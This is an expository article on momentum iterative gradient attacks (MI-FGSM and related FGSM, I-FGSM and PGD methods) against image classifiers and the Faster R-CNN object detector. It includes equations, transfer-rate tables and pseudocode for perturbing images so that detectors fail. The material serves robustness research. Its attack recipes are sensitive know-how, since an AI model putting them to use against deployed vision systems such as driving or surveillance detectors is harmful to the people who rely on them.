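# Momentum iterative gradient attacks (MI-FGSM) on Faster R-CNN and other object detectors

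## Background: gradient attacks and two-stage detectors

The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) computes small changes to an image that cause a neural network to make mistakes. It was designed in 2017 to attack image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. Other researchers have since used it against object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture. Much of that work concerns Faster R-CNN, a 2015 detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still describes Faster R-CNN as a leading choice for high-accuracy detection in autonomous driving, medical imaging and video surveillance.

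### Adversarial examples and the pixel budget

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in two small networks, while computed changes of about 0.06 on average fooled the same networks every time.

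Most later attacks instead fix in advance how large the change may be and search for the most harmful change within that limit. The limit is the perturbation budget, ε. Here it applies to each pixel value separately, which makes it a max-norm, or L∞, limit. If a red value is 120 and ε is 8, the attacked image may have any value from 112 to 128 there. The attacker may alter every pixel slightly, whereas a sticker attack can alter a small area by any amount.

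Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept ε to 16 or less in their main experiments, reasoning that people see such changes as faint noise, if they notice them at all. Papers that rescale pixels to the range 0 to 1 write an ε of 8 as 8/255, or about 0.031, which is easy to misread when comparing studies.

### From one gradient step to many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. The attacker feeds the network an image x with its correct label y and computes the loss J, the same measure of error that training tries to reduce. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of J with respect to each pixel value, while the network's weights stay as they are. Every pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

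$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the budget would increase it more. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that real networks are close enough to linear for the attack to work. In a linear model with n weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. With a fixed budget per pixel, this shift grows with n, and a colour image of 1000 × 600 pixels has 1.8 million values. In their best-known example, a change the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image was enough to alter the label given by the classifier GoogLeNet.

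FGSM needs a single gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that it was built for speed. Stronger attacks exist within the same budget, because the gradient at x describes the loss only near x, and a step of size ε can land where that description no longer holds.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore split the jump into small steps and computed a fresh gradient at each one. They called this the basic iterative method; the usual name now is iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM:

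$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

Clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. They used a step size α of 1, and their rule for the number of steps gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They compared the two methods on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, using the Inception v3 classifier. FGSM halved the accuracy even at ε = 2, but accuracy then barely fell further until ε reached 32. The iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM at every ε below 48. A targeted version of either attack uses a wrong label chosen by the attacker and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label.

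Projected gradient descent, PGD, is nearly the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train more resistant ones:

$$x_0 = x + u, \quad u \sim U(-\epsilon, \epsilon), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here u is random noise, drawn separately for each pixel value, and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside. With a per-pixel budget, projection is the same as clipping, because clipping each value gives the nearest allowed image. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) nevertheless lists projection instead of clipping as one difference between PGD and the basic iterative method. The actual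 difference is PGD's random start, which makes it possible to run the attack several times and keep the worst result. Against a digit classifier that Mądry's group had hardened, 40 steps from one start reduced accuracy to 93.2%, and 20 starts reduced it to 90.4%. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using three starts per image raised PGD's success rate on all the datasets tested.

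Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found many distinct maxima of the loss, all with nearly the same value. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher ones. The conjecture also covers MI-FGSM, which *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists as FGSM with momentum, because it only replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past ones. The evidence comes from classifiers of digits and small photographs, so it may not apply to detectors. If it does, momentum can hardly beat a well-run PGD when the attacker has the model's gradients, and any large advantage must appear when the attacker doesn't have them.

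### White-box and transfer attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation using the gradients of the model under test. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, define this setting as complete knowledge of the target's architecture, weights, training procedure and data. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and tests it on another, the victim, without using the victim's gradients. This is closer to the position of an outsider attacking a commercial system.

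Adversarial examples transfer because different networks share some of their errors, and the number shared depends heavily on the pair. When Szegedy and colleagues computed adversarial digits on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, a similar network with 100 units per layer misclassified 20.3% of them, while a classifier of a different design misclassified only 2.7%. Liu, Chen and colleagues later conducted what they describe as the first extensive study of transfer between large models, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016).

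More steps do not guarantee better transfer. Mądry's group tested a hardened classifier of small photographs (the CIFAR-10 collection) at ε = 8. It was right on 87.3% of clean images, and its accuracy under attack depended on which model supplied the gradients:

| Source of the gradients | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | 56.1% | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy | 67.0% | 64.2% |
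| A copy trained on ordinary images only | 85.6% | 86.0% |

In the white-box row, PGD removes six points more than FGSM, but its six extra gradients give no improvement when the ordinary copy is the surrogate. White-box strength is evidently a poor guide to transfer strength, although the 0.4-point gap is too small to show that iteration hurts, and a hardened victim is a special case.

### One image through Faster R-CNN

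A detector has more parts than the classifiers discussed so far, and each part is a possible point of attack. Faster R-CNN joins two networks. The first proposes candidate regions, and the second, taken from the earlier detector *Fast R-CNN* (2015), classifies them. Fast R-CNN needed a separate algorithm to supply the regions, and that algorithm took longer to run than the detector itself. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) replaced it with a small network that adds about 10 milliseconds per image.

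A typical image in the Faster R-CNN paper is 1000 × 600 pixels. The backbone turns it into a stack of feature maps. In the larger version of the detector, the backbone consists of the 13 convolutional layers of the classifier VGG16. Adjacent positions on the feature maps are 16 pixels apart in the image, which makes a grid of about 60 × 40, or 2,400 positions.

The region proposal network (RPN) slides a 3 × 3 window over this grid. At every position it starts from nine reference boxes, the anchors, with areas of 128², 256² and 512² pixels and width-to-height ratios of 1:1, 1:2 and 2:1. That gives roughly 20,000 anchors for the image. For each anchor the RPN outputs a score for "object" against "no object", whatever the class, and four offsets that adjust the box:

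$$t_x = \frac{x - x_a}{w_a}, \quad t_y = \frac{y - y_a}{h_a}, \quad t_w = \log\frac{w}{w_a}, \quad t_h = \log\frac{h}{h_a}$$

The subscript a marks the anchor, x and y are the centre of a box, and w and h are its width and height. For an anchor 128 pixels square centred at x = 400, offsets of t_x = 0.25 and t_w = 0.405 move the centre to x = 432 and widen the box to 192 pixels. Small changes in these outputs therefore shift or stretch a box in proportion to the anchor's size.

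Thousands of the adjusted boxes cover the same objects, so the detector removes near-duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS). Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, two boxes 100 pixels square, offset sideways by 20 pixels, share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the next box that remains. Ren and colleagues' system uses a threshold of 0.7, which leaves about 2,000 boxes. The 300 with the highest scores go on to the second stage as proposals.

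Region pooling then takes the part of the feature maps under each proposal and reduces it to a fixed-size grid, so that the same layers can process both large and small regions. These layers output a score for each object class and one for background, plus a second set of offsets that refine the box. The detector drops low-scoring boxes, applies NMS again within each class, and returns the remaining boxes.

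Ren's team also measured what each output of the RPN contributes by switching it off in a smaller version of the detector. With 300 proposals, removing the box offsets lowered accuracy (mAP, explained below) from 56.8% to 52.1%. Removing the scores, so that proposals were drawn at random from the boxes, lowered it from 55.1% to 44.6% with 100 proposals, but only from 56.3% to 55.8% with 1,000. An attack that just scrambled the ranking would therefore achieve little against a detector that keeps many proposals, though an adversarial ranking can be worse than a random one.

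The coordinates of the proposals depend on the image, but the quick joint training scheme in the Faster R-CNN paper treats them as constants. The gradient therefore reaches the backbone through the pooled features and the RPN's loss, but not through the proposal coordinates. An attack that backpropagates through such code uses the same approximation, so its gradient omits the effect of shifting a proposal on the class scores.

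The numbers above describe the 2015 system. *DetectorDetective* (Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues) uses a later version that extracts feature maps at five scales, passes on at most 1,000 proposals and reports at most 100 boxes. An attack paper with "Faster R-CNN" in its title may use either design, or something between them.

### One-stage and transformer detectors

One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes in one pass. Nguyen and colleagues explain that SSD uses anchors of preset shapes, the original YOLO used none, and YOLO's fourth version learned its anchors in training. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) describes DETR, a detector that needs neither anchors nor NMS. Its backbone extracts features. A transformer, a network built on attention between all parts of its input, then decodes a fixed number of learned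 vectors, called object queries, into one prediction each, either a class with a box or "no object". Training matches predictions to real objects one to one, which discourages duplicate predictions of the same object. *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) gives the number of queries as 100 on the MS COCO images and links it to the dataset's 80 classes, but the relevant quantity is the number of objects in an image, which averages 7 and reaches 63 in the training set. DETR and YOLO have no RPN to attack, but corrupting the backbone's features could harm all of these detectors.

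### Precision, recall and mAP

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by people. A reported box is correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a drawn box meets a set threshold, commonly 0.5. Each drawn box can match only once, so duplicates count as errors. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a box usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off for one class as the area under the precision-recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, and a lower mAP under attack means a stronger attack.

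Most of the figures come from two datasets, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO. VOC 2007 has 20 classes, with about 5,000 images for training and validation and 5,000 for testing. Faster R-CNN with VGG16 reached an mAP of 69.9% on it when trained on that dataset alone. MS COCO 2017 has 118,000 training and 5,000 validation images. Its standard metric also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which penalises loosely placed boxes and lowers the scores. Nguyen and colleagues reserve the name mAP for this average over thresholds. A ten-point drop therefore represents different amounts of damage on COCO and VOC.

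### One label against many boxes

A classifier gives one label per image, and an attack succeeds if it makes that label wrong. Faster R-CNN on VOC computes 21 class scores for each of 300 proposals, or 6,300 scores per image. Several proposals usually cover the same object. If an attack lowers the score of only the best one, non-maximum suppression (NMS) can keep a neighbouring proposal that it would otherwise have deleted, and that proposal may still have the right label.

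A detector can also be wrong in more ways than a classifier. Vellaichamy and colleagues followed PGD-attacked images through the detector and picked out three examples. In a photograph of a kite, the detector reported objects in the empty sky. In another image, it labeled a train correctly but moved the box. In the third, it kept the box around a bear but labeled the bear a dog. A classifier's loss covers only this last kind of error, because a classifier gives each image a single label. The examples were hand-picked, with no count of how often each error occurs.

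## The original attack: MI-FGSM on ImageNet classifiers

Dong, Liao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Intel Labs China introduced MI-FGSM as an attack on classifiers in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). They wanted to improve on I-FGSM, whose adversarial images often transfer to other models less well than those of FGSM. They argue that FGSM's single large step underfits the surrogate model, while I-FGSM's many greedy steps overfit it and end in errors peculiar to that model. They added momentum, a standard technique for training neural networks, to keep the strength of many steps without losing transferability.

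### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a number of steps T and a decay factor μ. The step size is α = ε/T, the running sum g₀ starts at zero, and x₀ is the original image. Each step then performs two updates, written here with h_t for ∇ₓJ(x_t, y), the gradient of the loss at the current image:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{h_t}{\|h_t\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

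The first update computes h_t, divides it by its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of all its entries), and adds it to μ times the earlier sum. The second moves every pixel value by α in the direction of the sign of the new sum. T steps of size ε/T can't change a pixel value by more than ε, so the published algorithm doesn't clip to the budget. An implementation still has to keep pixel values between 0 and 255.

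The division by the L1 norm has no equivalent in I-FGSM, which discards the size of the gradient when it takes the sign. Without the division, a gradient ten times larger would get ten times the weight in the running sum. Dong and colleagues added it after noticing that gradients varied widely in scale from step to step. Such variation is likely with the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. For an image recognised with p = 0.99, the factor starts at 0.01 and approaches 1 once the attack succeeds, so the late gradients could outweigh the early ones if they were not normalised. The paper notes that any other norm would also work.

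A gradient from k steps ago has weight μᵏ in the sum. With μ = 0.5, a gradient three steps old has one eighth the weight of the current one. With μ = 1, the paper's setting, all gradients have equal weight, so there is no decay even though μ is called the "decay factor". With μ = 0, only the current gradient remains and the method is I-FGSM again. Momentum adds almost no computation, since each step still needs one gradient and the only addition is a stored array the size of the image.

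The same running sum fits other kinds of attack. A targeted version computes the loss for the wrong label that the attacker wants, and subtracts the step instead of adding it. An L2 version limits the straight-line distance between the two images, which allows some pixels to change more than others. It replaces the sign with the sum divided by its own L2 norm:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \frac{g_{t+1}}{\|g_{t+1}\|_2}$$

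### A two-pixel example

Take an image with only two pixel values and set μ = 1, ε = 16 and T = 10, so that each step moves a pixel by 1.6. Suppose the first three normalised gradients are (0.7, 0.3), (0.8, −0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). Both attacks push the first pixel upwards three times, to a total of 4.8. They differ on the second pixel:

| Step | Normalised gradient | Running sum | Total change of second pixel, I-FGSM | Total change of second pixel, MI-FGSM |
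|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.3) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.2) | (1.5, 0.1) | 0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (2.1, 0.5) | 1.6 | 4.8 |

At the second step, the current gradient is negative for the second pixel, so I-FGSM undoes its first change to that pixel. The running sum is still slightly positive, so MI-FGSM keeps increasing the pixel's value. With a stronger reversal, such as a second gradient of (0.6, −0.4), the sum for that pixel would be −0.1 and both attacks would step back. The example is simplified, because the two attacks have produced different images after the second step and their third gradients would differ in practice.

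### Results with one surrogate

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, chosen so that all seven of their models classified every one correctly. Four models had ordinary training: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet. The other three had gone through ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples computed on several other models to the training data. The budget was ε = 16, with 10 steps for the iterative attacks and μ = 1. Success means the share of attacked images that a model misclassifies. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the results were:

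| Model tested | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, hardened with 3 models | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception v3, hardened with 4 models | 10.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, hardened | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

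The other three surrogates gave the same pattern. MI-FGSM transferred better than both FGSM and I-FGSM in all 24 pairs of different models. It more than doubled the success rate of I-FGSM in 20 pairs, and the smallest improvement was a factor of 1.8. I-FGSM did worse than single-step FGSM in 22 of the 24 pairs.

Momentum made no visible difference in the white-box rows. I-FGSM already succeeded on at least 98.6% of images with every surrogate, and MI-FGSM's success rates were within 0.1 points of I-FGSM's. These rates cannot show whether momentum finds a higher loss, because they were already near 100% without it.

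The results on the hardened models also limit the claim, because doubling a 4% success rate still leaves more than 90% of images correctly classified.

### Decay factor, number of steps and budget

"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" varies μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Success against each of the three normally trained victim models rises to a single peak near μ = 1 and then falls. At both ends of the range, the attack matches or resembles one that transfers less well, which helps to explain the peak. At μ = 0 it is I-FGSM. At μ = 2, after ten steps, the first gradient has 512 times the weight of the latest one, slightly more than the other nine combined. The attack therefore keeps moving largely in its initial direction, and the result is close to FGSM.

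They also varied the number of steps from 1 to 10. With a single step all three methods are identical, so I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both start at FGSM's 28.2% success rate against Inception v4. With more steps, I-FGSM's success rate fell gradually to 22.8%, while MI-FGSM's reached 48.8%. In the last test, they fixed the step size at 1 and varied the perturbation budget ε from 1 to 40, using more steps for larger budgets. Success against ResNet-152 grew roughly linearly with ε for every method, but fastest for MI-FGSM, which could therefore reach a given success rate with a smaller perturbation.

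Ten steps has since become customary, and later studies differ on what happens beyond that. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a ResNet-50 surrogate to attack Inception v3 at ε = 16. I-FGSM peaked at 37.1% after two steps and fell to 15.5% after 20, and MI-FGSM also deteriorated in longer runs. They attribute the decline to the sign step. Taking the sign of a number is the same as dividing it by its absolute value, so each pixel's effective step size is α divided by the absolute value of its gradient. The effective step size therefore grows as the gradient shrinks near a maximum, where an optimiser should slow down.

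Longer runs mostly worked better in other experiments. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) used a momentum attack that also transforms the image and smooths the gradient. Going from 10 to 50 steps raised its success against ordinary models by an average of 6.9%, but its success against hardened models rose and then fell. *SoK* (2023), a study of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, calls the usual number of steps arbitrary. Most attacks improved when it ran them for 100 steps instead of the 40 customary for targeted attacks. These studies used different attacks and step sizes, so they don't settle whether plain MI-FGSM gains from longer runs. They do mean that a ranking obtained at 10 steps may not hold at 50.

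### Several surrogates at once

An image that fools several models is more likely to fool another one. Dong and colleagues compared three ways of combining K surrogates into one attack. The attacker can average their losses, their predicted probabilities, or their logits, which are the raw class scores before a classifier turns them into probabilities. The third method computes

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, l_k(x), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

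and applies the cross-entropy loss once, to the combined scores. The authors' reason for preferring it is that logits retain finer detail about how each model ranks the classes.

"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" attacked three of the four normally trained models together and tested the resulting images on the fourth. With Inception v3 held out, MI-FGSM fooled it with 87.9% of images when averaging logits, 83.3% when averaging probabilities and 81.9% when averaging losses. Averaging logits also worked best when each of the other three models was held out, with success rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher than averaging losses.

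The same experiment allows a comparison between the value of momentum and the value of extra surrogates:

| Held-out model | MI-FGSM, best single surrogate | I-FGSM, three surrogates | MI-FGSM, three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.8% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 62.1% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.9% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

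For the three Inception models, adding two surrogates raised transfer rates about as much as adding momentum, and doing both raised them far more than either alone. A study that attributes a high transfer rate to MI-FGSM therefore has to report how many surrogates it used.

To attack each hardened model, the researchers generated adversarial images using the other six models together, over 20 steps. Momentum raised success from 18.7% to 40.3% on one of the hardened Inception v3 models, and from 9.9% to 23.3% on the hardened Inception-ResNet v2. The six surrogates included other hardened models, which an outside attacker may not have. The team used ensembles of this kind to win both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. The organisers ran each entry's images through all the submitted defences.

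Targeted transfer remained difficult. Even with six surrogates and ε = 48, three times the usual budget, MI-FGSM made the held-out Inception v3 output the chosen label for only 17.6% of images. I-FGSM did so for 9.0%, and neither attack reached 1% on the hardened models.

### Why momentum improves transfer

According to the main explanation in the 2017 paper, each classifier has small regions around an image where it alone makes an error, and the surrogate's regions appear as local maxima in its loss. I-FGSM follows the current gradient into one of these maxima and stops, so the resulting image fools only the surrogate. MI-FGSM's running sum of gradients steadies the direction and carries the attack past them.

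As evidence, Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaged over the 1,000 images, it was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. This confirms that MI-FGSM's directions are steadier, but the algorithm makes that almost inevitable. With μ = 1, the tenth gradient is only one of ten in the sum and can seldom change the sum's direction much. The measurement does not show whether I-FGSM ends in regions peculiar to the surrogate, or whether MI-FGSM avoids them. Testing that would require examining the losses of several models around the points where each attack stops.

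The paper also briefly offers a second explanation, that steadier directions make the L2 norm of the perturbation larger, which may itself help transfer. In the two-pixel example, neither attack has changed any pixel by more than 4.8 after three steps, but the L2 norm is 5.1 for I-FGSM and 6.8 for MI-FGSM, because one of I-FGSM's steps undid another. Over thousands of pixels, an attack that keeps reversing direction leaves much of its perturbation budget unused.

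The direction of a perturbation must matter as well as its size. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, except pixels already near 0 or 255, so its perturbation has the largest L2 norm that the budget permits. Yet in the paper's table, its success rate against Inception v4 is only 28.2%, compared with 48.8% for MI-FGSM. The perturbations from I-FGSM and MI-FGSM differ in both direction and size, however, and none of the tests separates the two effects.

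The L2 experiments don't control for the size of the perturbation either. Under the same L2 limit, adversarial examples made on Inception v3 succeeded against Inception v4 67.6% of the time with momentum and 39.9% without it. But ten steps of equal length reach that limit only if they all point the same way, so the attack with the steadier direction again ends up further from the original image. A proper control would enlarge I-FGSM's perturbations to the same L2 norm as MI-FGSM's and then compare how well they transfer.

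Later measurements support the suspicion that attacks with equal budgets can perturb images by different amounts. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) compared attacked and original images using the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger when two sets of images differ more in a neural network's features. At ε = 8, the distance was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM. *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020) attributes part of the larger perturbation to the sign function. Many entries of the running sum are small during the first three steps, but the sign function gives each of them a full step. The paper replaces it with the smoother tanh function, which gives small entries small steps.

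Another explanation concerns how pixels act in combination. Two parts of a perturbation interact if the effect of changing both differs from the sum of their separate effects. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) argues that momentum reduces these interactions in most cases, which would make a perturbation less dependent on combinations that affect only the surrogate. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) extends the argument to twelve techniques. Its proofs omit the sign and clipping operations, but MI-FGSM uses the sign at every step, so they apply only to a simplified version of the attack.

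### Momentum attacks on classifiers in 2026

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. For most untargeted attacks they used a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 images, ε = 16 and ten steps. They measured success on eight ordinary classifiers, four of them transformer-based, and on five defences. Their averages include the surrogate, which nearly every iterative attack fools, so the last column below leaves it out.

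| Attack | Main idea | Average with surrogate | Average without surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One full step | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | Small steps, current gradient only | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Running sum of gradients | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM | Momentum, with the gradient taken slightly ahead | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | Momentum, corrected with gradients from nearby images | 52.7% | 48.8% |
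| MEF | Search for flat regions of the loss | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| OPS | Random transformations and perturbations of the input | 91.2% | 90.4% |

MI-FGSM is now a weak attack by these standards. The gap is widest on victim models unlike the surrogate. Against ViT, a transformer-based classifier, MI-FGSM succeeds on 14.5% of images, compared with 68.4% for MEF and 90.6% for OPS. It is now used mainly as a component of other attacks. Wang and colleagues use it as the default optimiser for attacks that transform the input, change the loss, modify the surrogate or combine several surrogates. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) also presents momentum as the established remedy for I-FGSM's poor transfer, but notes that a considerable gap between white-box and black-box success remains.

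Attacks that run the same number of steps can require very different amounts of computation, because many of the stronger ones compute several gradients per step, on altered copies of the image. In timings from a benchmark that Tao and colleagues published in 2025, ten steps took 20.7 seconds for I-FGSM, 20.9 for MI-FGSM and 288.4 for NCS, an attack that samples the neighbourhood of each image. Of the images NCS made using a ResNet-34 surrogate, 62.8% fooled Inception v3, against 36.8% for MI-FGSM, but NCS took about 14 times as long. Tao and colleagues recommend reporting this overhead. They also found that several newer gradient methods failed to beat VMI-FGSM, which they take as a sign of unfair comparisons in the original papers.

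The 2025 paper's own proposal, AdaMI, keeps the running sum and replaces the sign. It divides each entry of the sum by the square root of a moving average of that entry's past squares:

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + (1-\beta)\, g_{t+1}^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha_t \frac{g_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1} + \delta}}\right)$$

All operations apply to each pixel value separately, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 0, the fraction reduces to the sign of the sum, as in MI-FGSM. With larger β, the step size depends on how the sum has developed. At ε = 8, AdaMI raised success against Inception v3 from 36.8% to 38.4%, and against the classifier DenseNet-121 from 47.2% to 51.5%. I-FGSM reached 20.6% and 24.9%. The AdaMI paper describes the improvement as marginal in some cases, and the Fréchet distance rose from 30.3 to 34.6.

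They argue that AdaMI provably converges on concave losses, while sign-based methods are not guaranteed to. *The Power of Decaying Steps* proposes a variant with a similar guarantee, which it gets by never letting a pixel's scaling factor grow. Both proofs assume that the budget is small enough for the loss to have a single peak or plateau within it. Mądry's group found many maxima, so the guarantees may have little relevance to real networks.

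AdaMI made a clearer difference in white-box attacks on two models that answer questions about images. In four tests, accuracy after MI-FGSM was within 1.2 points of accuracy after PGD, and in one PGD did slightly more damage. AdaMI lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.1 points more than MI-FGSM did, so changing how the attack scaled its steps helped more than adding momentum had.

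## Changing the loss: from one label to many proposals

MI-FGSM uses the gradient of a single number to determine which way to change each pixel. For a classifier, that number is the loss for one label. Faster R-CNN predicts many labels and boxes at once, but it is also trained to minimise a single number, the sum of four loss terms. The simplest way to adapt the attack is to increase that sum.

### The four loss terms

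Two of the terms come from the region proposal network (RPN). To train it, Ren and colleagues label each anchor by its overlap with the boxes that people have drawn. An anchor is positive if its IoU with a drawn box exceeds 0.7, or if it overlaps some drawn box more than any other anchor does. It is negative if its IoU with every drawn box is below 0.3. Anchors in between play no part. The objectness loss penalises wrong scores on positive and negative anchors, and the RPN's box loss penalises wrong offsets on the positive ones:

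$$L_{obj} = -\frac{1}{256}\sum_i \log q_i, \qquad L_{rpn\text{-}box} = \frac{10}{2400}\sum_{i \text{ positive}} \sum_{j} S(t_{ij} - t^*_{ij})$$

Here q_i is the probability that the RPN gives to the right answer for anchor i, t_ij is one of its four predicted offsets, and t*_ij is the offset that would fit the drawn box. The constant 256 is the number of anchors in a training sample, and 2400 is the approximate number of grid positions. The factor of 10 gives each anchor a weight of 1/240 in the box loss, close to its weight of 1/256 in the objectness loss.

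The other two terms come from the second stage. *Fast R-CNN* gives a proposal the class of a drawn box if their IoU is at least 0.5, and takes its background examples from proposals with less overlap. For R proposals, the class loss and the second box loss are

$$L_{cls} = -\frac{1}{R}\sum_r \log p_{r}, \qquad L_{box} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r \text{ not background}} \sum_{j} S(t_{rj} - v_{rj})$$

where p_r is the probability of the right class for proposal r, and v_rj is the right offset. Both box losses use the same function S, known as smooth L1:

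$$S(z) = \begin{cases} 0.5\,z^2 & \text{if } |z| < 1 \\ |z| - 0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The slope of S never exceeds 1, and it equals the error when the error is small. A well-placed box therefore contributes almost no gradient at first, and a badly placed one contributes a limited amount.

*On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) uses all four losses when the attacker will accept any kind of error. *ALLUDE* (2026) sums the same four to optimise camouflage textures for a rendered car. The relative weights come from training, where they matter little. When Ren's team varied the factor of 10 between 0.1 and 100, mAP stayed between 67.2% and 69.9%. The weights could matter much more to an attacker, because that same thousandfold increase in a term's weight would also increase its gradient a thousandfold.

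### The attack in pseudocode

With the sum in place of the classifier's loss, the attack is as follows:

```
Input: detector D, image x, labels y (boxes and classes),
       budget ε, number of steps T, decay factor μ

α ← ε / T
g ← 0
x_adv ← x
repeat T times:
    z ← resize(x_adv)                  # shorter side becomes 600 pixels
    run D on z in training mode, with the boxes in y resized to match
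    L ← L_obj + L_rpn-box + L_cls + L_box
    d ← gradient of L with respect to x_adv
    g ← μ · g + d / (sum of absolute values of d)
    x_adv ← x_adv + α · sign(g)
    clip x_adv to within ε of x, and to between 0 and 255
return x_adv
```

Apart from the resizing and the computation of L, every line matches the attack on classifiers by Dong and colleagues. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the whole detector. Chow, Liu and colleagues timed a ten-step sign attack on a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020). The attack took 1.68 seconds per image, including the final detection, compared with 0.14 seconds for detection alone. It did not use momentum, but adding momentum would barely have increased the time.

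### Where the labels come from

The loss compares predictions with labels, which on a benchmark are the boxes drawn by annotators. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) excluded the VOC 2012 test set because it has no public annotations from which to compute attacks. An attacker altering a new photograph also has no annotations to use.

One solution is to run the detector on the clean image and treat its confident detections as ground truth. This suits an attacker who wants to change the detector's output, whether or not that output was correct. Chow and colleagues likewise measure several kinds of success against the clean-image output.

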